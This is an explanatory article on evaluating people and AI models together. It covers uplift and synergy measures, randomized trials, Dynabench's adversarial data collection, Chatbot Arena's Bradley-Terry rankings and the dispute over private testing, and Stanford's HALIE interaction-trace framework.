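# Evaluating People and AI Models Together: Methods, Results and Adoption by Frontier Laboratories

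## What is measured when a person and a model are tested together

Human-AI evaluation is AI testing that measures what people achieve when they use a model. Most published scores for AI models come from tests without people, in which software gives the model a set of tasks and marks its answers. Most people, though, use a model as part of their own work. They describe a symptom or paste in a broken program, read the reply, and decide what to do with it. A score for the model alone doesn't show how the person improves or worsens the result. Since about 2021, researchers have included people in tests in several ways, from public websites where anyone can chat with competing models to randomized trials with programmers and with novices in biology. The results are easy to misread because studies involve people in very different ways, and one set of scores can support two opposite conclusions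 that are both true.

### Static benchmarks and system cards

A static benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which software scores a model, with no person taking part. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of questions from academic and professional subjects. HumanEval consists of short programming problems, and a model passes a problem if its code works. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, describes such benchmarks as valuable because they are standardized and repeatable and make models easy to compare.

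They are also cheap to repeat. Writing the questions and the answer key can be expensive, but it only has to be done once. After that, testing another model costs little beyond the computing time for its answers, so a laboratory can rerun the whole set on every intermediate version of a model in training. Nobody has to recruit or pay participants, and fatigue doesn't affect the results. The main technical worry is that test questions leak into training data, so a high score may reflect exposure to the answers. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) describes this as a growing problem as models and their training sets get larger.

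Even a benchmark with no leakage cannot show how a model affects its users' performance, because it involves no users. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for experiments with human participants, states that a high benchmark score does not imply that the model's users will do better on real tasks.

Benchmark scores often appear in a system card, the report a laboratory publishes with a new model to describe its tests and risks. OpenAI describes its card for GPT-5.6 as "a detailed report of the work we did to understand and mitigate" safety risks before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers topics including biological and chemical risks, cyberattack capability, resistance to misuse, alignment and general capabilities. California's *Business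 and Professions Code section 22757.12* now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments before or when they deploy a new frontier model, and a system card containing those summaries meets the requirement.

### Four roles for a person in a test

A person can grade outputs that a model has already produced. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), for example, paid annotators compared conversations from Chat Llama 2 with conversations from ChatGPT on a seven-point scale. The rater may have no use for the answer and does nothing with it after grading. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes these raters as measurement instruments. This seems right, because the grade measures the model's performance, and the rater's own abilities affect it only as a source of error.

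A person can also attack the model to find errors. This is usually called red-teaming when the aim is to elicit harmful or forbidden output; a milder version looks for ordinary questions that the model gets wrong. The tester interacts with the model, adapting to each reply, but the result is a collection of failures or a rate of successful attacks. It shows the model at its worst and gives little indication of what a typical user would experience. Vaccaro and colleagues add that red-team exercises usually stop as soon as harmful text appears. Stopping there leaves unknown whether anyone could have used the text and whether an ordinary web search would have served just as well.

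In another kind of test, people bring their own questions, talk to two models and pick the one they prefer, and the organizers turn many such votes into a ranking. This is closer to ordinary use than rating is, since the person wanted something from the conversation. But the vote records only a preference, and nobody checks what the person did afterwards. A vote for a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one counts the same as any other. The test also doesn't compare using a model with having none, so even the top-ranked model might leave its users no better off than a search engine would.

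In the remaining role, the person does a task with the model's help, and a grader marks the result: the diagnosis, the working program, the laboratory plan. Only this arrangement measures the human-AI pair, meaning one person and one AI system working on the same task and treated as a single unit. Everything that happens between them feeds into the mark. If the user leaves out an important symptom, or ignores a good suggestion, the score falls. If the user catches the model's mistake, it rises. (A test of this kind can record more than the final mark; HALIE, a framework for scoring whole interactions, also takes in the process and the user's own opinion of it.)

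"Human evaluation" can refer to any of the four. "Interactive evaluation" is also ambiguous, and a test described this way may not measure a person and a model together. In the narrow sense, it is a test in which a person exchanges inputs and outputs with a model and the evaluators score the exchange or its result. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes interactive from static tests by whether they capture several turns of a conversation or the effect on the user over time, though it treats the distinction as a spectrum. By this definition, a study in which people grade single replies is static, while an automated test can be interactive if a language model realistically simulates the user. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) defines the term more broadly to include tests of models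 that work with software tools or other AI agents, which may not involve a person.

### Uplift and synergy

Suppose people working alone get 50% of a set of tasks right, the model alone gets 70%, and people working with the model get 65%. Five quantities follow.

| Quantity | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted score | What people achieve without the model | 50% |
| Model-alone score | What the model achieves without a person | 70% |
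| Assisted score | What people achieve with the model's help | 65% |
| Uplift | Assisted score minus unassisted score | 65 − 50 = 15 points |
| Synergy | Assisted score minus the better of the two scores achieved alone | 65 − 70 = −5 points |

People with the model scored 15 points higher than people without it, so the model helped them. They also scored 5 points lower than the model would have scored alone, so their involvement made its results worse. The first comparison subtracts the score of people alone from the assisted score, and the second subtracts the score of the model alone.

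Whether uplift or synergy matters depends on the decision being made. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) point out in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* that legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation in some settings. A hospital that must have a doctor make the diagnosis cannot use the model alone, even though the model would score 70%. It has to choose between the doctor alone at 50% and the doctor with the model at 65%, so uplift is the right measure. A company that is free to let the model do the whole job should look at synergy, and in this example it would do better to use the model alone if it cares only about accuracy. Uplift is also the right measure for misuse, because the danger lies in what a malicious person can do with the model that they could not do before.

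The negative synergy arises because the person spoils more of the model's right answers than they fix wrong ones. If the model alone would answer 70 of 100 tasks correctly, a person who accepted all its answers would also score 70. A score of 65 means the person lost five more right answers than they gained, for example by spoiling 12 and fixing 7. If the person alone is wrong on 50% of tasks and the model on 30%, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of tasks. Someone who always picked the right answer when either had it would then score 85%. How much the pair could gain from better judgment depends on how much their right answers overlap. If the person is right only where the model is also right, even perfect judgment would score no more than 70%.

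Vaccaro and colleagues ask for at least three conditions in studies of dangerous capabilities: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Researchers need the people-alone scores to calculate uplift, and the model-alone scores to distinguish real collaboration from a person relaying the model's output. The tasks and marking have to be the same in all three conditions so that the scores can be compared.

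Terms vary across the literature. Vaccaro and colleagues use "human augmentation" for positive uplift, where the pair beats the person alone, and "synergy" only where the pair beats both the person and the model. Their 2024 definition of "negative synergy" is narrower than a minus sign in the table above because it requires the pair to do worse than both. A pair scoring 65% would not qualify if the two scored 50% and 70% alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), the same three researchers, use the phrase for any shortfall against the better party. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* reasonably prefers "treatment effect" to "uplift", because "uplift" implies an improvement even though a model may make people perform worse, in which case uplift is negative.

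Some studies divide where others subtract. The uplift ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues propose is the assisted score over the unassisted score, here 65/50 = 1.3, and their synergy ratio is 65/70, or about 0.93. A ratio picks up something that a difference hides: going from 5% to 20% is also a gain of 15 points, but it means four times as many successes. If nobody succeeds unaided and somebody succeeds with the model, the ratio is infinite, and the proposal treats this as a warning that the model has given people an ability they lacked altogether. The authors also hold that ratios make different tasks and measures comparable. That is less convincing. Going from 90% to 95% gives a ratio of only 1.06, yet it halves the number of errors, so the size of the effect depends on whether one counts successes or failures. On a subjective quality scale, where the zero point is arbitrary, a ratio means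 even less. (Haupt and Brynjolfsson's proposal for centaur evaluations, in which a person and an AI system solve tasks jointly under set rules, borrows the economists' production function to relate the pair's output to what each side puts in.)

### Random assignment, control groups and confidence intervals

Measuring uplift requires knowing how the assisted people would have done without the model, which nobody can observe directly. Comparing people who already use AI with people who don't is unreliable, because the users may be more motivated or skilled. Testing the same people first without the model and then with it mixes the model's effect with the effect of practice. Random assignment deals with both problems, because the groups then differ only by chance in skill, motivation and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. An uplift trial is an experiment that randomly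 assigns people to work with or without a model, or with different models, and compares their results.

The people without the model are the control group, and their average is the unassisted score. They usually have some other tools, and Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving them the web search and documentation they would normally have, so that uplift means a gain over existing tools. Keeping them from using AI is hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns that search engines increasingly have AI built in and that participants can use a commercial chatbot at home. If a fifth of the control group in the example did so and scored 65% like the assisted group, the control average would rise to 53% and the measured uplift would shrink to 12 points, even though the model's true effect had not changed.

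Some people in the assisted group will also depart from the study plan by not using the model. If only 60% use it, and access makes no difference to the rest, an average gain of 15 points across the group means an average gain of 25 points among those who used it. The 15-point gain is the effect of offering the model, and the 25-point gain is the effect of using it.

Chance also affects the result, and a confidence interval shows how much. Suppose each group has 100 people, each person attempts one task, and 50 people pass in the control group and 65 in the assisted group. The estimated uplift is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 28.5. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated a new interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true uplift. With 20 people in each group and the same pass rates (10 and 13 passes),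 the interval would run from about −15 to 45.

The synergy estimate is less certain. Even if the model-alone score of 70% is known exactly, the interval for synergy with 100 assisted people runs from about −14 to 4 percentage points. This experiment would support the claim that the model helps people, but it would not establish whether adding people lowers the model's score. Distinguishing a 5-point gap from zero would take more than 350 people in the assisted group.

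Methodologists disagree about how much certainty to demand. The 33 guidelines set a strict threshold for new causal claims, to keep false positives from setting bad precedents in a young field. If the model has no effect, a difference as large as the one observed should occur by chance less than once in 200 experiments. The 15-point uplift with 100 people per group would fail that test, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3 times in 100. Vaccaro and colleagues, writing about dangerous capabilities, keep the conventional threshold of 5 in 100 and worry more about experiments that miss a real danger. They want trials large enough to detect the smallest worrying effect at least 95% of the time, and they reject "no significant difference" as evidence of safety unless a further test shows that any effect is too small to matter. They are surely right on that last point, because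 the trial with 20 people per group would find no significant uplift even though its data would be compatible with a gain of 40 points.

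## Dynabench and Chatbot Arena: the public tests live models

Dynabench and Chatbot Arena are websites where people outside the laboratories test AI models. On Dynabench, which Facebook's AI research group opened in 2020, people try to make a model give a wrong answer. On Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started in 2023, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. Nobody on either site does the same task with and without a model, so neither site can measure uplift. Dynabench is now a small project inside an industry consortium. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a company that investors valued at $1.7 billion in January 2026.

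### One round on Dynabench

Dynabench was a response to frustration with benchmarks that soon became too easy for models. Meta AI's launch post, *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), reports that models took about 18 years to match people on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only about a year to beat them on GLUE, a group of language tasks. High scores also hid models' use of shortcuts. In one well-known test, a model had to judge whether a statement was true given a passage, and it could do well without reading the passage. In another, about pictures, the answer to "how many" questions was so often "2" that guessing it raised a model's score.

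A person who notices such a trick can write a question that defeats it, and Dynabench organizes many people to do this in rounds. For each round, researchers choose one or more of the best available models and put them online. A participant writes an example, gives the correct answer, and sees the model's prediction almost at once. In the launch post's example, the participant writes a restaurant review that calls the tacos "to die for" and then complains that it "stinks" not to be able to come back soon. A human reader would recognize the review as praise, but a model may label it negative because of the word "stinks".

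Other people then check the examples that fooled the model, because a participant could otherwise appear to fool any model by marking a wrong answer as correct. The researchers train a new, stronger model on the old data plus the new examples, and participants try to fool that model in the next round.

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, score each model by its validated model error rate, or vMER (some papers write "verified"):

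vMER = model errors that other people confirmed ÷ all examples that people wrote

Suppose people write 1,000 examples. The model disagrees with the writer on 450 of them, and the checkers side with the writer on 350 of those, so the vMER is 35%. The other 100 disagreements don't count against the model, because the writer was wrong or the example was ambiguous.

The platform opened with four English-language tasks:

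| Task | What the model has to decide | Rounds | Examples | vMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | Whether a passage makes a statement true, false or neither | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | Which words in a passage answer a question | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment analysis | Whether a text is positive, negative or neutral | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech detection | Whether a text expresses hate against a protected group | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

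These results do not show that hate speech is the hardest task. Kiela and colleagues warn that the interfaces and models differed between tasks, and the people differed too. The hate speech project hired analysts and gave them training and feedback, and trained analysts may be better at finding a model's weak spots than crowdworkers, who do small paid jobs online.

The error rate also can't show whether a model is useful, because the writer already knows the right answer, doesn't need the model, and often earns a bonus when the model fails. Kiela and colleagues chose this adversarial setup deliberately, arguing that a model's worst case matters more than its average case in critical systems. They note that the same platform could also host cooperative tasks.

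### How the error rate fell below one in ten

Dynabench's natural language inference task continued ANLI, a project that Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had run for three rounds and described in *Adversarial NLI*. Each crowdworker received a passage and a target answer, and had to write a statement for which that answer was correct but the model would give a different one. One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model classified it as neither following from the passage nor conflicting with it. Two other people then checked each apparent error, and it counted only if both agreed with the writer or, when they disagreed with each other, if a third person sided with the writer.

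| Round | Model to fool | Errors before checking | Verified error rate | Average tries per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.68% | 18.33% | 3.4 |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | 16.59% | 8.07% | 6.4 |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models with more training data | 17.47% | 8.60% | 6.4 |
| All | | 18.54% | 9.52% | 5.7 |

BERT and RoBERTa are language models from 2018 and 2019, much smaller than today's chatbots. The verified rate fell by more than half after the first round. It rose slightly in the third round because Nie and colleagues added news, fiction and court transcripts to the Wikipedia passages. On the Wikipedia passages alone, it fell again, to 6.92%.

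These rates are per attempt, which makes the models look harder to fool than they were. In the later rounds, workers could try up to ten times per passage. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, someone who used all ten would fool the model on 57% of passages.

A falling rate can also mean that the writers have run out of ideas. Nie and colleagues treat the rate as a measure of model quality only if the annotators stay equally good and the passages equally difficult. Kiela and colleagues took the drop below one in ten as a sign that crowdworkers would soon not be enough, and predicted that expert linguists would become essential. The rate also depends heavily on the task. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021) applied the method to questions about pictures, found a validated error rate far above ANLI's 9.52%, and concluded that models were much easier to fool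 on that task.

The 33.24% error rate in the Dynabench table looks odd beside these figures. The first three rounds supplied 169,265 of the 170,294 examples, at an overall error rate of 9.52%. Even if all 1,029 remaining examples had fooled the model, the four-round rate would be only about 10%. The published figure presumably describes the fourth round alone, and it isn't evidence that models had become three times easier to fool.

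### Does training on the examples help?

Dynabench's founders hoped that the examples would also make better training data. Nie and colleagues found that a RoBERTa model trained on ordinary data answered 31.1% of the ANLI test questions correctly, compared with 53.7% when its training also included ANLI examples. Its score on SNLI, an older benchmark, did not fall. But the test questions came from the same process as the new training examples, so the gain could mean that the model understood language better or that it had become used to a particular kind of trick question.

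Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tried to separate these explanations with a randomized experiment on the Dynabench interface. They randomly assigned 741 crowdworkers to three groups. The first wrote questions meant to fool the model BERT, the second wrote questions meant to fool another model, ELECTRA, and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model present. All three groups worked from the same pool of passages and got the same base pay, and workers in the first two groups earned an extra 15 cents for each question that fooled their model. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

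Models trained on the trick questions usually did better on other trick questions. RoBERTa gained 6 to 9 percentage points on three such test sets. But on 12 other question-answering datasets, these models typically did worse than models trained on the ordinary questions. This is fairly damaging to the original hope, because those 12 datasets are closer to the variety of questions a deployed model would get. To his credit, Kiela, who led the Dynabench paper, helped run the test.

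Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of data, but the theory behind Dynabench is that the benefit builds up as models and writers respond to each other. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) ran 20 rounds. To keep this feasible, it used only ten passages and collected 550 statements per round, with each round taking about a day. Some workers faced a model that improved after every round, others a model that never changed, and others no model. Eight specialists wrote the test questions without trying to fool any particular model.

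Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. Its advantage then disappeared, and by round 20 the model trained against its own improving versions made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data. So many rounds of this training can help, even though a single round may well be worse than none. But the test questions concerned the same ten passages as the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether 20 rounds would also have fixed the weakness that Kaushik and colleagues found on unfamiliar datasets.

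Running that many rounds on a large scale would be expensive. Kiela and colleagues estimated that an ANLI example cost about $1.00, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for examples in two older datasets that people wrote without a model. They expected the cost to rise as models got harder to fool, but argued that a dataset that lasted longer could still be good value. For training, they recommended mixing examples written to fool a model with ordinary ones.

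### Dynabench after Facebook

Adding a task to Dynabench at first took months of programming. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) cut this to minutes. A researcher describes the task in a short configuration file, and the software builds the web pages and the scoring system. The file might state, for example, that people enter an image and a question and the model returns text. By then the platform had 24 tasks, 559,229 examples from 5,595 crowdworkers, and 589 uploaded models. A large machine translation contest used the site only for its leaderboard and automatic scoring, so not all of this activity involved people testing models.

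Facebook then handed the platform to MLCommons, the consortium behind MLPerf, a standard set of speed tests for AI hardware. When it took over, MLCommons counted more than 1,800 registered users and more than 500,000 examples. (The user count is lower than the crowdworker count, probably because paid workers came through other services and didn't register.)

Dynabench still exists, but there is little sign of activity. It belongs to an MLCommons research group whose page, *Data-centric ML*, lists plans for three new tasks a year and experiments with large language models, and a goal of finding sustainable funding. MLCommons' *Pull requests* shows that in early 2024 the changes awaiting approval in Dynabench's code repository were automatic updates to outside software. In July 2025, MLCommons' GitHub page listed 22 stars (roughly GitHub's version of bookmarks) for the repository and 1,421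 for one of the consortium's speed tests. Stars are a crude measure, and some users will have starred Facebook's original repository instead.

Dynabench didn't keep people coming to its site, though its launch post may have been right that the process "cannot saturate" because people can always look for new weaknesses. One likely reason is that Dynabench needed answers that were clearly right or wrong. Chatbots produce free text, and Kiela and colleagues acknowledged that it was much less straightforward to decide when a model had failed at writing it. Another likely reason is that fooling a model takes work, and most participants needed to be paid to do it.

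### Blind votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena avoids both problems. Visitors can use the latest models for free and ask whatever they want, and the site doesn't need a set of correct answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the site as similar in spirit to Dynabench but on a far larger scale.

A visitor types a prompt, and the site sends it to two models it chooses. The replies appear side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can ask follow-up questions before choosing a winner, declaring a tie or marking both replies as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a famous brand can't sway the result. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which uses the votes to study rising standards among human judges, notes the further advantage that many of the models are fixed versions, so the public judges the same model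 over many months.

By January 2024 Chiang and colleagues had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people on more than 50 models. The average conversation had only 1.3 turns, so most voters asked one question, read two answers and chose. They did not work through a problem with a model over a longer exchange.

To test the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge a sample of 160 contests for each of two pairs of models. The students didn't know which model had written which answer, and they spent three to five minutes checking facts in each contest. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues consider this good agreement, and it is good for a free public website. But they attribute most of the gap between the two ranges to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual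 errors. The voters also saw less difference between strong and weak models. They preferred GPT-4 Turbo to the much weaker Llama 2 13B in 81% of the sampled contests, while the two students who re-judged those contests preferred it in 87% and 89%.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find an answer, rather than how well a model performs in long, consequential tasks. "Persuasive" is a bit harsh, given the agreement between users and the students, who checked facts. The point about long tasks is hard to dispute, since most of the conversations end after one question.

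### From votes to scores

A simple percentage of wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every competitor a single score and predicts each contest from the difference between two scores. On the scale that Arena displays, the formula is:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) ÷ 400))

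*AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly column on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported the ranking for 16–22 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1527 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came seventh with 1503. With a 24-point lead, the chance that a voter prefers Gemini to Claude is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−24/400)), or about 53%, which is close to a coin toss. A lead of 100 points would raise the chance to 64%, and a lead of 400 points would raise it to 91%, or odds of ten to one.

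The software chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. If voters prefer A to B at odds of 2 to 1 and B to C at odds of 3 to 1, the method predicts that they will prefer A to C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if A and C were never compared. This assumes that one score per model is enough for every kind of question, but early data from Chiang and colleagues suggest that it often isn't. With another model as the judge, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B in 97% of contests on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. An overall score averages over such differences, so it depends on the mix of questions that visitors ask.

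It is also unclear whose preferences the score averages. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mostly AI hobbyists and researchers. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the released votes don't identify the voter, and that one person may have cast many of them. That analysis counts a tie as half a win for each model and excludes votes for "both are bad". The exclusion illustrates a basic limit of the method, which is that Bradley-Terry scores measure only how models compare with each other. Adding 100 points to every model's score would change no prediction, and the ranking would stay the same if every model got worse by the same amount.

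The differences between the top models are now often too small to interpret. In early September 2026 the leading model had 1507 ± 5 points and the next had 1505 ± 4, according to IT之家. In November the models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of each other. Claude Fable 5.2 had the same score as Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from the same company. The newer model may be no better at the sort of question Arena's visitors ask, or it may be better in ways they can't detect from reading one answer.

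### Launches and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Small differences matter commercially because first place is good publicity. *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product* reported that Arena's rankings had become "something of an obsession among model makers". Laboratories also test models on the site before releasing them. Google's image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image first appeared there under the codename "Nano Banana", which Arena later used to advertise it.

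The leading model could change within days. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes one week in November 2024 in which a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another Google model took the lead back on the 21st. No company develops a new model in a week, and Singh and colleagues suspected that the large laboratories had several versions on the site at once, under false names, and could choose which one to publish.

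Singh and colleagues examined about two million contests involving 243 models. They found that Meta tested 27 private versions on the main site between January and March 2025, before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that Google tested ten. Academic laboratories tested none, from which they inferred that only some developers knew private testing was available. Arena didn't require developers to publish the scores of all the versions they tested.

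Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Each score depends partly on luck, and the highest of several is likely to be a lucky one. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. They also submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

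The paper gives inconsistent estimates of the distortion. In one place its simulation shows a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. A rough calculation shows how much of this could be luck. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 11. The best of ten identical models would therefore score about 16 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 21 points too high. Only 14 points separated first place from third in the November 2026 ranking, so luck alone could change the order of the top three. But a gain of 50 or 100 points would require versions that really differ in how much voters like them, in which case the developer has partly just picked a better model, at least by Arena's standard. The effect of luck also shrinks as votes accumulate. With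 a margin of error of 5 points, the best of 27 identical models would score only about 5 points too high.

The complaint that Arena distributes its data unequally is at least as serious. Developers see what visitors ask in each contest their models enter, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. Private versions and the site's choice of which models to show both added to the imbalance. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of contests, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for the start-up Reka. The site had also quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

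Such data can be valuable for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic test built from Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the added data brought little benefit on other tasks. This is the best evidence that a laboratory can improve its Arena score without making a generally better model, though it doesn't prove that any laboratory did so. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that Arena standing "may partly reflect adaptation to the platform".

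Many of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena, and they disclosed this. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to check the interpretation, but the counts of private models and the experiment with identical copies don't depend on it.

### Arena's rules and its business in 2026

Arena's published rules now address part of the criticism. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, limits the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public. Anyone can inspect the ranking software and a fraction of the votes, and a public log has recorded every change of method since July 2025. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* allows a score before release only if the developer publicly promises to release the model within two weeks. The developer must also give Arena access to the model for at least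 30 days, and a public model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard.

These rules should stop a developer from advertising the score of a model that nobody else can use. A laboratory could still comply with them after testing 27 versions and releasing the one that scored highest, perhaps by luck. Singh and colleagues had also asked that every score remain public, including those of private versions, and suggested a limit of about three versions per developer at a time.

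The dispute did Arena no visible harm. The research firm Sacra reports that monthly visitors doubled from 5 million in January 2026 to 10 million in June, by which time the site had collected 82 million votes. It had also hosted 700 million conversations, or roughly eight or nine for every vote, so the ranking reflects only the minority of conversations in which someone voted.

Arena began as an academic project and now sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. It launched a paid service for laboratories and other businesses in September 2025, charging customers according to the number of votes and prompts they use. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* estimates that by June 2026 the service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. The title compares Arena to Nielsen, which measures television audiences. Broadcasters likewise pay for the ratings that advertisers use to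 judge them. Arena's business gives it reason both to protect its reputation for neutrality and to avoid upsetting its largest customers.

In 2026 Arena moved closer to real work by adding an Agent Mode, which separately ranks models on tasks that take many steps. Within about a month, usage had reached 5 million turns a month. A longer task gives users more evidence for judging a model than a single answer does. Even so, IT之家 cautions that all of Arena's rankings reflect users' subjective preferences and do not measure absolute ability.

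## HALIE: scoring the whole interaction on five tasks

HALIE (Human-AI Language-based Interaction Evaluation) is a method for recording and scoring everything a person does while working with a language model. Arena's ranking uses only the vote at the end of a conversation, while HALIE also includes the user's questions, time spent, edits to the model's text and opinion of the help. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) introduced the method in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) and tried it on five tasks with four models. They concluded that a model that scores better on its own is not always a better assistant. The evidence for that is weak, but there is much stronger evidence for the simpler finding that people did far better on exam questions with one of the four models than with the other three.

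### The system and the interaction trace

Lee and colleagues point out that people use a language model as part of a system, which has three parts. The model takes a text prompt and returns a continuation. The user interface is the set of text boxes and buttons on the screen. The system logic connects the two and determines what text to send to the model and what to do with the reply. Two products with the same model can behave quite differently if one sends the model the whole conversation each time and the other sends only the latest message.

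At any moment the system is in a state, which consists of the text on the screen plus anything hidden that the system needs, such as earlier conversations. An action is something the user does through the interface, such as pressing a key or clicking a button. A transition function then works out the next state. If the user has only typed a letter, the function adds the letter to the box. If the action calls for the model, the function goes through three steps:

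1. CreatePrompt builds a prompt from the current state.
2. QueryLM sends the prompt to the model and collects one or more replies.
3. ShowCompletions puts the replies on the screen.

The loop runs until the user finishes. The result is an interaction trace, a list of states (s) and the actions (a) that the user took in them:

[(s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂), (s₃, a₃), …]

Mina Lee, the lead author, had already used such traces in CoAuthor, a platform that records how people write with a model. Her Stanford thesis, *Designing and evaluating language models for human interaction*, presents CoAuthor as the step before HALIE. The traces are timestamped, so a researcher can replay a session and see where someone got stuck.

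The framework is for one person working with one model. It excludes people who only read and grade finished answers, because they can't influence what the model writes.

### One exam question, step by step

One of the study's questions is what percentage of people believed, before President Nixon resigned, that he should be removed from office. The options are 79%, 98%, 33% and 57%. In the first state, the screen shows the question, the options, and empty input and output boxes.

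Suppose the user types "Nixon approval rating after watergate", one of Lee and colleagues' example queries. Each keystroke is an action that adds a letter to the box. The user then clicks "generate". CreatePrompt copies only the typed words, so the model receives neither the question nor the options. QueryLM requests a reply of up to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and ShowCompletions puts the reply in the output box.

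If the reply doesn't help, the user can try again, for example by asking whether 79 percent of people wanted Nixon removed. The model has no record of the first attempt. Eventually the user selects an option and clicks "next". The trace holds both queries, the time between them and the final answer. Software can mark that answer as right or wrong.

A full session had eleven questions, including one to check that the worker was paying attention. Each worker answered half of the questions with a model's help and the rest without help. The instructions prohibited search engines, and a warning appeared if the worker switched to another browser tab. At the end, the worker rated the model's fluency, helpfulness and ease of use.

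The wording of a query could greatly affect the model's answer. In a follow-up post about the traces, Stanford CRFM describes a user who included the word "impeached" in a prompt and got invented poll results. The same model answered correctly when the prompt was closer to a standard test question. A static benchmark with one fixed wording would not have revealed this difference.

### Eight kinds of measure

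Lee and colleagues classify their measures by three two-way distinctions, which give eight combinations. A measure can concern the output or the process that led to it. It can reflect the view of the user (first person) or of somebody outside the interaction (third party). Third-party measures include counts that software makes from the trace. A measure can also concern quality or preference, which differ because a reader may think a story is well written and still not like it.

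| Target | View | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Third party | Quality | Share of exam questions answered correctly |
| Output | Third party | Preference | How interesting outside readers find a metaphor |
| Output | First person | Quality | How fluent the user finds the replies |
| Output | First person | Preference | How satisfied the user is with the finished sentences |
| Process | Third party | Quality | Number of queries per exam question |
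| Process | Third party | Preference | Number of queries during a crossword |
| Process | First person | Quality | How helpful the user finds the model |
| Process | First person | Preference | How much the user enjoys the session |

Most benchmarks cover only the first row. The scheme is a useful checklist for designing a study, because it is easy to forget to ask users what they thought or to check whether they were right.

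It is less useful as a strict classification. The number of queries is treated as a sign of wasted effort in the exam but as a sign of engagement in the crossword, where someone who sends 40 messages may be having fun or may be making no progress. "Ease" counts as a preference in the paper's overview and as a quality in its full list of measures. The full list also lacks a third-party rating of how interesting the metaphors were, so the study seems to have used only seven of the eight combinations.

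### Four models and 1,015 traces

Lee and colleagues collected 1,015 traces in English in the spring of 2022, with workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. They paid the workers at least $18 an hour.

| Task | Workers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Social dialogue | 189 | Chatted with a model about an everyday situation |
| Question answering | 342 | Answered multiple-choice exam questions |
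| Crossword puzzles | 350 | Worked on a puzzle for 30 minutes with a model in a chat window |
| Summarization | 39 | Corrected a model's summaries of news articles |
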